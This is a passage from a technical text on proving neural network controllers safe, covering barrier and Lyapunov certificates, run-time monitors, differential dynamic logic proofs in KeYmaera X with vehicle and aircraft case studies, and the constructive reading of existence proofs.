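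The vehicle may still be safe when the proof fails. The larger set |x| ≤ 2 is invariant as long as 1 + D ≤ 2, so a different certificate covers disturbances up to 1. If D is greater than 1, the vehicle is unsafe.

| Largest disturbance | Invariance of the set from −1 to 1 | Invariance of the set from −2 to 2 | Safety of the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Holds (next state at most 0.6) | Holds (at most 1.1) | Proved |
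| 0.6 | Fails (1.1 is possible) | Holds (at most 1.6) | Proved, but only with the larger set |
| 1.1 | Fails (1.6 is possible) | Fails (2.1 is possible) | False: repeated disturbances of 1.1 take the vehicle from 1 to 1.6, 1.9 and 2.05 |

The disturbance also weakens the stability claim. Without it, V(x) = x² is a Lyapunov function, because each step reduces V to a quarter of its value. With disturbances up to 0.1, a vehicle at 0 can move to 0.1, so V can rise near the target. V is certain to fall only where 0.5·|x| + 0.1 < |x|, or |x| > 0.2. One can therefore prove at most that the vehicle approaches the band |x| ≤ 0.2, and a certificate of convergence to exactly 0 would be false.

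### Learning a candidate and checking it

An engineer can guess an invariant set for a plant with one state variable, but a plant with six or ten usually requires a search. The common approach is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis (CEGIS). A *learner* trains a network as a candidate certificate function, often together with the controller, and a verifier looks for states that violate the certificate's conditions. Any violations are added to the training data, and the loop repeats until the verifier finds none or time runs out.

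The vehicle example shows one round of the loop. Suppose the learner proposes |x| ≤ 0.1 as an invariant set. The verifier returns x = 0.1 with d = 0.1 as a violation, because the next state is 0.15, which is outside the set. The learner then proposes |x| ≤ 0.3. From any state in that set, the next state has magnitude at most 0.25, so the verifier accepts.

Li and colleagues found that the loop often fails if it starts from a poor candidate, because violations accumulate faster than training can remove them. They therefore train in two stages. The first produces a controller that already works from most states, along with a rough estimate of its region of attraction. They pick some training states inside the current estimate and some outside, and they enlarge the training domain whenever a simulated path that converges goes outside it. Choosing training states at random works poorly. For a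 cart that balances a pole, the region they eventually found filled less than 1% of the training domain, so nearly all random states would have been outside it.

The second stage is the counterexample loop. To find violations, the program searches for states with a high value of

L(x) = min(∇V(x)·f(x), V(x) − c′, c − V(x)).

This is positive only if all three terms are. A positive value therefore means that V is rising at x and that x lies between the levels c′ and c, where V should fall. Training then changes the two networks to make V fall at that state. The search uses projected gradient descent, which can miss violations, so finding none is only a signal to stop training. The verifier α,β-CROWN then provides the proof, using an extension by Li and colleagues that bounds the gradient of V as well as V itself.

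On the systems that could be verified, this verification method was 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal, a general solver for formulas about real numbers that earlier work relied on. The certified regions of attraction had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Volume matters because a stability certificate covers only starting states inside its region, so a true certificate for a tiny region may be useless in operation.

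These certificates also leave out a small set around the target. Training doesn't make V exactly 0 at the target, so some violations nearby are unavoidable, and the verifier checks the decrease only where V is between a low level and a high one. The system is therefore shown to enter the small set and stay there, as the vehicle does with its band. Li and colleagues consider this enough for most practical purposes if the set is small. How small it must be depends on the application, so the certificate should state its size.

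Newer work brings the verifier's methods into training. Shi, Li and colleagues, in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, split the state space into subregions during training and reuse them for the final verification. On a model of a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions, they report verification more than 11 times faster and a region of attraction 164 times larger than for the best earlier controller trained on counterexamples.

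Some certificates don't come with a fixed controller. Abate distinguishes functions that fit a particular trained controller from *control* Lyapunov and *control* barrier functions, whose conditions require only that some suitable command exists in each state. A program still has to find that command while the system is running, typically by solving an optimisation problem at each step. A recipient should check which kind they have, because a control function doesn't show that the network on board chooses a suitable command.

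### TorchLean's controller experiment

*TorchLean* includes an experiment modelled on the two-stage method. Its Lyapunov conditions are V(x) ≥ 0 and ∇V(x)·f(x) ≤ −ρ(‖x‖) on a region, where ρ sets how fast V must fall at a given distance from the target. To check them, Lean would divide the region into boxes and confirm that, in each box, V's lower bound is at least 0 and the upper bound on its rate of change is at most some negative number. If the boxes that pass cover the region, V falls throughout it. Stability would also require an invariant set inside the region, because a path can leave the region while V is still falling.

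The results in *TorchLean* are about the search for counterexamples. Two versions of the second stage started from the same trained weights, and each examined ten candidate states with a single step of gradient search.

| Version | Time | Candidates with a positive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Python | about 0.015 s | 9 of 10 |
| TorchLean | about 1,212 s | 7 of 10 |

*TorchLean* doesn't define the loss in the last column, but in the method it follows, a positive value marks a violation. If the same is true here, the Python version found nine states where the Lyapunov condition fails and the Lean version found seven, so the column shouldn't be read as a success rate. Neither number measures how safe the controller is, and with only ten candidates the difference between them means little. The Lean version took about 80,000 times as long, but every calculation followed a definition of 32-bit floating-point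 arithmetic inside Lean, so it is clear what the program computed. That makes the numbers easier to interpret, but they still come from a search, which doesn't prove anything about the states it didn't check.

The experiment also produced one bound for a whole set of inputs. Using CROWN, TorchLean calculated that the loss is at most about 0.1869 everywhere in a small box. The upper bound would have to be below 0 to rule out violations in the box. A bound of 0.1869 is consistent with violations throughout the box or with none. The loss may instead be the penalty that Li and colleagues use in training, which is 0 where V is falling and otherwise equals the rate at which V rises. In that case, the bound shows only that V rises no faster than 0.1869 in the box, so V could still be rising there.

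So the bound does not prove stability, even for the small box. A proof would need the invariant set, as well as negative upper bounds on the rate of change of V for boxes that cover the whole region outside the small set around the target. If the seven positive candidates are real violations inside that region, no such proof can exist for these weights, and training would have to continue.

A stronger external verifier might supply the missing bounds, but Lean can't yet confirm them. In TorchLean's documentation, *Two-Stage Verification Workflows* explains that Lean can read a file of results from α,β-CROWN and check its structure, such as whether the dimensions match. The files don't yet contain a proof of the bounds that Lean could check in full. A claim that Lean "checked" a controller's certificate may therefore mean only that it checked the file's format, not the bounds.

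### Random disturbances and probability bounds

The conditions so far assume the worst disturbance within fixed limits. Wind and sensor noise often have no useful limit, but engineers may know how likely different values are. For such systems the certificate is usually a *supermartingale*, a quantity that can rise in a particular run but whose expected value after the next step is never greater than its present value.

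To limit the probability of reaching a forbidden state by p, a function V can satisfy these conditions:

1. V(x) ≥ 0 for every state x.
2. V(x) ≥ 1 for every forbidden state x.
3. V(x) ≤ p for every starting state x.
4. In every state that is not forbidden, the expected value of V after the next step is at most V(x).

If each run is stopped as soon as it reaches a forbidden state, the fourth condition ensures that the average of V over all runs never rises above its starting value, which is at most p. At any later time, V is at least 1 for the runs that have reached a forbidden state and at least 0 for the others, so the fraction that have reached one is at most p. This holds at every time, so the probability of ever reaching a forbidden state is also at most p.

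Suppose that the vehicle's disturbance d follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.1, independently at each step. Large disturbances are then extremely rare but never impossible. Over unlimited time, one of them will push the vehicle out of the safe set with probability 1, so no certificate could give a useful bound. A certificate for a fixed number of steps can use a weaker version of the fourth condition, which lets the expected value of V rise by at most c per step. The probability of reaching a forbidden state within N steps from a starting state x is then at most V(x) + c·N.

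The function V(x) = x²/4 is at least 1 wherever |x| ≥ 2. Its expected value after one step is (0.25·x² + 0.01)/4, which is at most V(x) + 0.0025, so c = 0.0025. For a vehicle that starts at the centre of the lane, the certificate shows that the probability of leaving the safe set within 100 steps is at most 0.25. The true probability is below 10⁻⁶⁰, so the bound is correct but extremely loose, and a better choice of V would give a much smaller one. A probability bound is an upper limit, not an estimate of how often the system fails.

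A bound of 0.001 means that if the system ran many times from the stated starting states, with disturbances from the stated distribution, at most about one run in a thousand would reach a forbidden state. It doesn't mean that the proof has a 99.9% chance of being right, or that the controller works in 99.9% of states. The bound also depends on the distribution, so if gusts come in clusters and the proof treats each step as independent, the real probability may be higher than 0.001.

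Supermartingales can also show that a system reaches its target. If V is never negative and its expected value falls by at least some fixed amount e per step until the target, the system starting from state x gets there with probability 1, in at most V(x)/e steps on average. This condition doesn't ensure that the system avoids forbidden states on the way. According to Abate, certificates for reaching a target while avoiding forbidden states combine this kind of argument with one for avoidance.

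### Checking a learned certificate while the system runs

Proving the conditions for every state can take too much computation when there are many state variables. Henzinger and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of test points. If a given precision needs 100 points along each axis, a system with six variables needs 100⁶, or a trillion. A path about as long as one axis needs only about 100. Any one run visits only a tiny part of the state space, so most of the work in a full proof concerns states the run never reaches.

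Their alternative is a *monitor*, a program that runs alongside the controller and checks a learned barrier function only near the states that the system is about to visit. At regular intervals it does the following:

1. It observes the current state.
2. It calculates a region that is certain to contain the system's path for a short time ahead.
3. It checks whether the barrier conditions hold everywhere in that region.
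4. If they don't, it issues a warning, which can trigger a fail-safe such as an emergency stop.

The system needs some time h to carry out the fail-safe, so the monitor has to warn at least h in advance. If the monitor observes the state every ε seconds, each check has to look 2ε + h ahead and finish in less than ε. This is because a check may take nearly ε to finish, its result is used for another ε until the next one is ready, and it must still cover the following h at that point. For a vehicle that needs 3 seconds to stop and a monitor that observes it every 0.1 seconds, each check covers 3.2 seconds and has to finish in less than 0.1 seconds. Under these assumptions, Henzinger and colleagues prove that a positive verdict guarantees that the certificate conditions hold along the system's actual path for the next h seconds.

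For barrier functions built from ReLUs, the monitor examines the linear pieces of the network that the predicted region touches. Henzinger and colleagues report that the monitor detected violations with little overhead in a simulation of a satellite approaching another spacecraft.

The monitor can work without information about the controller's internals, but it needs a reliable way to calculate which states the system can reach. If the real system can leave the predicted region, the guarantee no longer holds. An unnecessarily large region is sound, but it can cause false alarms by including unsafe states the system would never have reached. The theorem only ensures that the warning comes in time, so the fail-safe also needs its own safety argument.

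A monitor of this kind can't show before deployment that the controller is safe. A year without warnings shows that the conditions held along the paths the system took that year, but they could still fail in the next unusual state. At any moment, the operator has a proof that covers the next few seconds and, if the next check fails, enough time to stop.

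## Proving safety for unlimited time from a control envelope

A *control envelope* is a rule that gives, for each state, all the actions proved safe there. It doesn't depend on any one network, so it remains valid after retraining, whereas a barrier function that fits one trained controller may not. Engineers prove once that the plant stays safe for unlimited time if every action comes from the envelope. They then either prove that a particular network chooses only such actions or install a program that blocks all others.

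### A logic for decisions and motion

A controller makes decisions at separate moments, and the physical system it controls moves continuously between them. *Differential dynamic logic* (dL) describes both with *hybrid programs*, which are written in a small programming language with seven kinds of statement. *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers* (Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues) summarises them roughly as follows.

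| Statement | Effect |
|---|---|
| x := e | Sets x to the value of e |
| x := ∗ | Sets x to any real number |
| ?Q | Continues only if Q is true |
| {x′ = f(x) & Q} | Lets x follow a differential equation for any length of time while Q stays true |
| α; β | Runs α and then β |
| α ∪ β | Runs either α or β |
| α∗ | Repeats α any number of times, including zero |

The formula [α]P is true if P holds after every possible run of the program α. A typical safety claim has the form

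start → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe.

It means that a system that begins in a state satisfying "start" is safe after any number of rounds in which the controller acts and the plant moves, so the claim covers trips of any length. It also covers the time between decisions, because the differential equation may stop at any moment.

A misplaced test can make the formula true for an unsafe system. A run that fails a test ends there, and the formula does not cover it, so the test can remove dangerous runs from the model.

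### The braking rule

Suppose a car is d metres from a stationary obstacle and driving towards it at speed v. It can brake at B = 5 m/s², coast, or accelerate at A = 2 m/s², and its controller makes a decision at least every T = 0.1 seconds. The car is safe while d ≥ 0.

With full braking, the car needs v²/(2B) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s. Its spare distance is s = d − v²/(2B). If s is negative, a crash is unavoidable.

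Each metre of travel reduces d by one metre. If the car accelerates at rate a, each metre also raises v² by 2a, which lengthens the stopping distance by a/B. The spare distance therefore falls by 1 + a/B metres per metre travelled, which is 1.4 metres when the car accelerates and 1 metre when it coasts. When the car brakes fully, the spare distance doesn't change, because the stopping distance shrinks as fast as the distance to the obstacle.

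Before the next decision, an accelerating car travels at most v·T + A·T²/2 = 2.01 metres. It may accelerate only if it has at least 1.4 × 2.01 metres to spare:

d ≥ v²/(2B) + (1 + A/B)·(v·T + A·T²/2) = 40 + 1.4 × 2.01 ≈ 42.8 metres.

A direct calculation gives the same result. After accelerating for 0.1 seconds, the car has travelled 2.01 metres and is moving at 20.2 m/s, so it needs another 40.804 metres to stop. The rule is a special case of the one that *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) uses for cars on a highway.

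| Action | Spare distance used in 0.1 s | Smallest d at which it is safe at 20 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 0 m | 40 m |
| Coast | 2 m | 42 m |
| Accelerate | 2.814 m | 42.814 m |

As a hybrid program, the envelope offers three choices, two of which start with a test:

- ctrl = (a := −B) ∪ (?(s ≥ v·T); a := 0) ∪ (?(s ≥ (1 + A/B)·(v·T + A·T²/2)); a := A)
- plant = t := 0; {d′ = −v, v′ = a, t′ = 1 & t ≤ T and v ≥ 0}

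The claim to prove, for all positive A, B and T, is

v ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0 → [(ctrl; plant)∗] d ≥ 0.

(Prebet and colleagues' model also sets a car's acceleration to 0 once it has stopped, which this small version leaves out.)

### The proof in KeYmaera X

KeYmaera X is an interactive theorem prover for dL. To prove a claim about a loop, the user usually has to supply an invariant, which here is "v ≥ 0 and s ≥ 0". It holds at the start because it is also the start condition, and it implies safety because d ≥ v²/(2B) whenever s ≥ 0. The remaining step is to prove that one round of control and motion preserves it.

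For this step, the prover splits the program into one case for each action. In each case, the spare distance changes at the rate s′ = −v·(1 + a/B), so the calculation above gives the most that can be lost in one round. The test before the action ensures that the car has at least that much to spare. Braking needs no test because it uses up no spare distance.

The proof steps turn the claim about programs into inequalities over the real numbers, which KeYmaera X passes to a decision procedure. Kopylov and colleagues report that the prover's core, which checks that each step follows from the rules of dL, has about 2,000 lines of code. Because the proof uses letters rather than specific numbers, it covers a lorry with weak brakes as well as a sports car.

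Larger models take much more work. Kopylov and colleagues spent several person-months on an envelope for a ground vehicle, partly on rewriting inequalities until the decision procedure could handle them. Some of this work may soon need less human guidance. *LLM-Powered Automatic Theorem Proving and Synthesis for Hybrid Systems and Games* (2026) uses a language model to propose strategies that keep a system safe.

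### From the envelope to a condition on the network

Suppose a network reads d and v and returns three scores, for braking, coasting and accelerating. The car takes the action with the highest score. The envelope proof applies to this network if the following holds for every v ≥ 0 and every d ≥ v²/10:

- if coasting has the highest score, then d ≥ v²/10 + 0.1·v;
- if accelerating has the highest score, then d ≥ v²/10 + 1.4·(0.1·v + 0.01).

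This condition doesn't involve time or motion, because the envelope proof already covers them. A network verifier can check it as a property of the network's inputs and outputs.

A network that accelerates at d = 42.5 metres and v = 20 m/s breaks the condition. One tenth of a second later, the car is 40.49 metres from the obstacle and needs 40.804 metres to stop. Even if it brakes fully from then on, it hits the obstacle about 3.7 seconds later at 1.8 m/s. A test that covered only the first three seconds would miss the collision.

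### VerSAILLE step by step

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), turn this reasoning into a general method called VerSAILLE.

1. *Prove the envelope.* A person proves start → [(ctrl; plant)∗] safe in KeYmaera X, with an invariant J, or takes such a proof from the literature.
2. *Derive the network's specification.* A tool called ModelPlex converts ctrl into a formula M about the current state and the new action. If M is true, the envelope allows that action in that state. The specification is that whenever J holds, the network's action satisfies M.
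3. *Verify the network.* A verifier searches for an input at which J is true and M is false.
4. *Carry the result back.* If the verdict is UNSAT, a theorem gives start → [(network; plant)∗] safe.

The last formula requires the network to be expressed in dL. Teuber and colleagues do this with a *nondeterministic mirror*, a hybrid program that sets the outputs to arbitrary numbers and then tests whether they match the numbers the network computes. Only the network's outputs pass the test, so the mirror behaves exactly as the network does. Nobody has to run the mirror or analyse it by hand.

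The theorem's proof is by induction on the number of rounds. The starting state satisfies J. Suppose the state after some number of rounds also satisfies J. The UNSAT verdict then ensures that the network's next action satisfies M, so ctrl could have chosen the same action. The envelope proof therefore covers that round, so the state after it is safe and again satisfies J.

The theorem assumes a sound verifier. A false UNSAT verdict would leave the conclusion without support, however carefully someone had proved the envelope.

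A second assumption, which is easier to miss, is that the system stays within the range of inputs the network was trained on. The method lets engineers add this assumption as a test after the plant's motion, and the theorem doesn't cover runs that fail it. A recipient should ask why the system can't leave the range, or what takes control if it does.

### Specifications with curves

The condition for the braking car contains v², but most network verifiers accept only linear constraints. Teuber and colleagues therefore developed a second method, Mosaic, and a tool, N3V, that applies it to ReLU networks. Mosaic encloses each curve between straight lines and splits the specification into linear queries for an ordinary verifier. Because the lines only approximate the curves, some of the violations this verifier finds are false.

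Mosaic then checks each violation exactly. The network is linear in the region around a violation where every ReLU keeps its phase, so an exact solver can check the original nonlinear specification with only a few variables, one per network input. This step makes the method complete as well as sound.

The splitting makes verification faster. For one aircraft collision-avoidance network, directly expanding the specification could produce up to 39 trillion combinations of constraints, whereas Mosaic produced about 19,000 queries.

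### Case studies and counterexamples

Teuber and colleagues' first example is a cruise controller that follows a car driving at constant speed. They checked networks for relative distances up to 100 and relative speeds between −200 and 200. The larger network, with 256 ReLU neurons, produced unsafe actions for about 3% of its inputs, and some of these led to crashes in simulation. After two more rounds of training that often started in the unsafe regions, N3V proved the network safe everywhere in this range except at distances below 0.08, which an emergency brake could cover.

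The proof for the retrained network took 124 seconds and establishes safety for unlimited time. In the same comparison, a tool that follows the closed loop forward in time needed 711 seconds to prove safety for 0.1 seconds of operation, starting from 0.009% of the states. Anyone who reuses this envelope should work from the published KeYmaera X files, because the printed equation for the change in speed is v′ = a in one place and v′ = −a in another.

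The second case study uses networks that advise pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft approaches. The envelope came from an earlier dL proof about ACAS X, a collision avoidance system. Each previous advisory has its own network of 270 ReLU neurons. N3V checked eight of these networks for the case where the other aircraft is in level flight.

| Previous advisory | Verdict | Counterexample regions | Time |
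|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | 0 | 0.35 h |
| Do not descend | Safe | 0 | 0.28 h |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 h |
| Climb at 1,500 ft/min or more | Unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 h |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 h |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 h |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 h |
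| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 h |

The regions differ in size, so their number doesn't measure how dangerous a network is. In one counterexample, the network reverses earlier advice to climb and tells the pilot to descend, which leads to a near collision six seconds later.

The two "safe" verdicts leave out the advisory "clear of conflict", so they don't rule out that a network wrongly reports no danger. They also apply only to level flight. When Teuber and colleagues searched cases in which the intruder climbs or descends, they found counterexamples for these two networks as well.

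In the third study, an airship had to avoid obstacles in gusty wind. The trained network completed a test of 30,000 time steps without a crash. N3V then found potentially unsafe actions in large parts of the input space and confirmed counterexamples in 72 regions. The test had drawn gusts at random, which very rarely produces a sequence that causes a crash, but the envelope has to allow for every permitted sequence.

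### The neural highway car

Prebet and colleagues applied the same method to a case study that the organisers of the ABZ 2025 conference had set. Their envelope covers two cars on a straight lane. They proved that the cars always stay at least one car length apart, for a trip of any length, under these assumptions:

- The controlled car's software runs at least once every T seconds, though the intervals may vary.
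- The car can always brake with at least a guaranteed deceleration. It may sometimes brake harder, up to a known maximum.
- The other car may brake at that maximum at any time, and its reactions can be faster.
- Neither car reverses or exceeds the speed limit.
- If the controlled car is behind at the start, it is far enough back to stop in time with the guaranteed braking alone.

A similar start condition applies when the controlled car is in front. KeYmaera X checks each of the two main proofs in less than 17 seconds.

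This theorem didn't apply to the networks that came with the case study. Their outputs didn't mean what the written specification said, so the networks neither met nor failed the condition. The specification listed the actions as brake, idle or accelerate, but the supplied networks raised or lowered a target speed. If the car was driving at 10 m/s with a target of 20, "braking" lowered the target to 15 and the car sped up.

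Prebet and colleagues trained two new networks with the specified actions, and both failed. The researchers then started simulations from inputs in the counterexample regions.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexample regions | 14,917 | 11,059 |
| Verification time | 3.6 h | 1.9 h |
| Crashes found from counterexamples, default traffic | 538 | 4,852 |
| Crashes found from counterexamples, front car brakes hard | 3,593 | 8,713 |
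| Crashes in 1,000 sampled test runs, front car brakes hard | 996 | 0 |

The first network was trained in traffic where the car ahead rarely braked hard. For the second, Prebet and colleagues added emergency braking to the training and made the task easier by assuming that the car's brakes always deliver a deceleration of 5 m/s². This network passed all 1,000 test runs, but thousands of simulated crashes were still possible from other starting states.

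In 221 of these crashes, the car braked fully from a state in which the proof guarantees that braking is enough. These apparent contradictions of the theorem came from the simulator, which moves the cars in small time steps. With finer steps, full braking prevented these crashes, but the network's own choice of action still caused a crash in almost all of these cases.

### Enforcing the envelope at run time

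If a network fails verification, engineers can still use the envelope to check each action before the car carries it out. The check evaluates ModelPlex's formula M on the current state and the proposed action, which takes very little computation. If M is false, the system takes a different action that the envelope allows, such as full braking when the car is approaching an obstacle.

This monitor only has to compare the action with a formula, because a proof already covers every state. Henzinger and colleagues' monitor, by contrast, checks an unproved barrier function.

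Prebet and colleagues tested two versions of the monitor on their first highway network. One replaces a forbidden action with the fallback. The other, a *shield*, takes the allowed action that the network ranks highest. When the car in front braked hard, the network crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs without a monitor and in none with either version. They wrote the monitor in Python, so it lacks the guarantees of VeriPhy, a pipeline that produces verified machine code for such monitors.

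A monitor also needs an allowed action to fall back on. Kopylov and colleagues proved that one exists for a vehicle that drives to a waypoint, a target with a position and a heading. In their first theorem, they proved that a safe action keeps the vehicle in a safe state. In their second, they proved that in every safe state, unless the vehicle has already arrived, some steering choice remains safe for some time greater than zero. The second theorem gives no minimum for that time. This is enough for their model, where the controller can act at any moment, but a controller with a fixed interval between decisions would need a stronger result.

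Nobody verified the waypoint network itself. An early version reached over 99% of randomly chosen feasible waypoints in a simple simulation, where the monitor also worked. The real vehicle responded less quickly and accurately than the simulated one, so the team trained a new network in a more realistic simulation. The envelope assumes that steering takes effect instantly. Kopylov and colleagues write that the safety net is "not yet applicable to the real vehicle", and the network drove the real vehicle without it.

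Engineers can also compare recorded runs with a proved model without intervening. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, 2026) does this for the non-neural controller in Autoware, an open-source autonomous driving system. It proves a waypoint model in KeYmaera X and then checks whether simulated drives met the model's assumptions. The vehicle reached its targets to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres and 0.8 m/s. Such a check can reveal that a controller doesn't match its model, but it comes too late to prevent an unsafe action.

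### Importing numerically computed safe sets

The envelopes described so far came from people who understood the plant well enough to write down a rule. Numerical tools can compute safe sets for more complicated plants, but they round their results, and nobody has proved their highly optimised code correct. *From Zonotopes to Proof Certificates* (Hellwig, Schäfer and colleagues, 2026) uses such a tool to search for a safe set and dL to check the result.

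The tool looks for a set of states from which some permitted action always returns the system to the set by the next decision, without breaking a safety limit on the way. It describes the set as a *zonotope*, which is all points c + G·λ where c is the centre, G is a matrix and every entry of λ lies between −1 and 1. In two dimensions, this is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn.

The proof then has to show that one zonotope, containing all states the system can reach, lies inside another. KeYmaera X's general decision procedure is too slow for this, so the numerical tool supplies a witness. To show that the zonotope with centre c and matrix G lies inside the one with centre b and matrix H, it is enough to find a matrix Γ and a vector β with

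H·Γ = G and H·β = b − c,

where the absolute values in each row of Γ and β together add up to at most 1. Every point of the first zonotope then equals b + H·(Γ·λ − β), and the condition on the rows keeps each entry of the bracket between −1 and 1. The point therefore belongs to the second zonotope.

In one dimension, zonotopes are intervals. The interval from 1 to 2 has center c = 1.5 and half-width G = 0.5, and the interval from 0 to 4 has center b = 2 and half-width H = 2. The witness Γ = 0.25 and β = 0.25, whose sum is 0.5, shows that the first interval lies inside the second. As with a Farkas vector, checking the witness takes only arithmetic. Hellwig and colleagues also prove a version with a small margin for error, so that a tool can search with rounded numbers and KeYmaera X can check the result exactly.

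Hellwig and colleagues' two examples, a moving mass and a jet engine, don't involve a neural network, and neither has a complete certificate. The researchers confirmed by looking at a plot that one set lies inside the other, although their theorem would allow a formal proof. The moving-mass example also includes a disturbance that can shift the position by up to 0.1·t metres in t seconds, but the printed error bound is only about 0.000001·t, so it can hold only for the system without the disturbance.

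### What each route certifies about the network

| Route | Claim about the network | What must run during operation |
|---|---|---|
| Verify the network against the envelope | In every state of the invariant within the stated range, its action is one the envelope allows | The network |
| Enforce the envelope at run time | None | The network, the monitor and the fallback |
| Compare recorded runs with the proved model | Its behaviour matched the model in those runs | The network and a recorder |
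| Import a computed safe set | None, until someone adds one of the routes above | Depends on the added route |

After retraining, the envelope proof remains valid for all of these routes because it doesn't depend on the network. A verified network needs a new certificate, while a monitor can protect the new version immediately. But verification can allow a network to operate where no simple fallback exists.

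A supplier who relies on a monitor may call the product a "verified neural controller". The proof then covers the network, monitor and fallback together, and it would hold even if the network chose its actions at random. A recipient who needs a claim about the network itself should ask for the UNSAT verdict on the envelope's specification and a certificate that supports it.

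## Constructive demonstration and truth claim: the two readings

Kopylov and colleagues proved that their vehicle has a safe steering choice in every safe state until it arrives. There are two ways to read such a theorem. On the *constructive reading*, its proof is a method that takes a state and returns a safe steering choice. On the *truth reading*, the theorem means that at least one possible choice is safe, and the proof doesn't have to show which one. Some proofs support both readings, and others support only the truth reading.

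The constructive reading goes back to the Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer, who held in his 1907 dissertation that mathematics consists of constructions people carry out in their minds. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Development of Intuitionistic Logic* (2008) explains, Brouwer thought that language only describes these constructions and that mathematical truth doesn't depend on it. Around 1930, his student Arend Heyting and the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov used this idea to explain the logical words. In 1967, the American mathematician Errett Bishop showed that much of analysis, the theory behind calculus, can still be proved when every proof has to be a method.

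### What the logical words mean

| Claim | Truth reading | What a proof must provide on the constructive reading |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Both hold. | A proof of A and a proof of B |
| A or B | At least one holds. | A proof of A or a proof of B, with a label showing which |
| If A, then B | A is false or B is true. | A method that turns any proof of A into a proof of B |
| Not A | A is false. | A method that turns any supposed proof of A into a contradiction |
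| For all x, P(x) | P holds for every object in the domain. | A method that takes any x in the domain and returns a proof of P(x) |
| There is an x with P(x) | P holds for at least one object in the domain. | A particular x and a proof of P(x) |

Logicians call the right-hand column the Brouwer–Heyting–Kolmogorov interpretation. It depends heavily on what counts as a "method". Anne Troelstra and Dirk van Dalen, who wrote the standard version, noted that the clauses can be read so broadly that all of classical logic satisfies them. If any function counts as a method, even one nobody can compute, then there is a method for answering every question that has an answer. The clauses separate the two readings only if a method must be something a person or computer can carry out.

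The readings differ most clearly over the law of excluded middle, "A or not A". On the truth reading, the law always holds, because A is either true or false. On the constructive reading, a proof of the law would be a method for proving or disproving any given A. For example, the claim that every computer program either stops eventually or runs forever is obvious on the truth reading. A constructive proof of it would be a method that takes any program and reports which it does, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

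Constructivists don't claim that the law of excluded middle is false for some particular A, since that would be a contradiction. If "A or not A" were false, A would be false, because A implies "A or not A". But then "not A" would be true, which also implies "A or not A".

For this reason, excluded middle is harmless in proofs of negative claims such as UNSAT. Suppose a proof shows that a violation is impossible if A holds and also impossible if A doesn't hold. If there were a violation, A could not hold, so "not A" would hold, but that also rules out a violation. The violation is therefore impossible, and we never had to determine whether A holds. The soundness argument for Marabou's proof trees can use the step "z is at most 0 or at least 0" in the same way, without a method for finding the sign of every real number.

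### An existence proof without a method

An irrational number, such as √2, is one that can't be written as a fraction of two whole numbers. A short proof shows that there are irrational numbers x and y for which x^y is rational. It starts with r = √2^√2 and has two cases.

- If r is rational, take x = √2 and y = √2.
- If r is irrational, take x = r and y = √2. Then x^y = √2^(√2·√2) = √2² = 2, which is rational.

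One of the cases must apply, so the proof is complete on the truth reading. But it gives two candidate pairs without showing which one works. A much harder theorem from 1934 implies that r is irrational, but the short proof doesn't use that theorem.

Another proof of the same claim gives both numbers, x = √2 and y = log₂ 9. Then x^y = 2^((log₂ 9)/2) = √9 = 3. If y were a fraction m/n, then 2^m would equal 9^n, and an even number would equal an odd one. Both proofs establish the same claim, so a reader can't tell from a theorem's wording whether its proof supplies the object it mentions.

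The short proof narrowed the search to two pairs, but other existence claims give no candidates. Classical mathematics takes it as an axiom that every non-empty set of real numbers with an upper bound has a least upper bound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Brouwer's followers reject this axiom because they know of no general method for constructing the least upper bound.

### Proofs as programs

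The constructive clauses resemble the specification of a program. The Curry–Howard correspondence, named after the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard, makes this resemblance exact. In it, a proposition is a data type, and a proof of the proposition is a program that produces a value of that type. A proof of "A and B" is a pair, a proof of "A or B" is a value with a label showing which of the two it proves, and a proof of "if A, then B" is a function. In *Sundholm's explanation of meaning*, Piccolomini d'Aragona (2025) describes the operations for computing with these proofs, which are taking one component of a pair, applying a function, and choosing between two functions according to the label.

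Consider the claim that every natural number n is even or odd, which means that there is a k with n = 2k or n = 2k + 1. The proof has three lines:

- 0 is even, with k = 0.
- If n is even with some k, then n + 1 is odd with the same k.
- If n is odd with some k, then n + 1 is even with k + 1.

These lines are also a program. Given n = 3, it computes "even, 0", "odd, 0", "even, 1" and "odd, 1" in turn, and the last result means that 3 = 2·1 + 1. The method is correct but slow. For a number near a billion, it takes about a billion steps, whereas a person could just look at the last digit.

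Before anyone runs it, the program with input 3 is already a proof that 3 is even or odd. Its result, "odd, 1", is what logicians call a *canonical* proof, because it has the form that the clause for "or" requires. In *Tarski Lectures*, Martin-Löf (2012), the logician whose type theory several proof assistants build on, defines a proof in general as a program that yields a canonical proof when run.

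The short proof about √2 fails as a program at its first step, which depends on whether r is rational. The proof doesn't establish which case holds, so the program can't choose a pair. Excluded middle doesn't always prevent a proof from yielding a method. Logicians know how to convert a classical proof of an arithmetic claim into a method for finding m when the claim has the form "for every n there is an m with a property that a program can test".

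Martin-Löf connects the two readings by removing information and restoring it. Someone who has a proof a of a proposition A may say only that A is true, but they must be able to supply a. If the claim is "P or Q" and a listener asks which one is true, only someone with access to the proof can answer. *Questions of Proof* (Sundholm 1993) quotes the mathematician Hermann Weyl, who made a similar point in 1921. For Weyl, "2 is an even number" is a real judgement, and "there is an even number" is only an abstract of it.

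### Whether proof explains meaning

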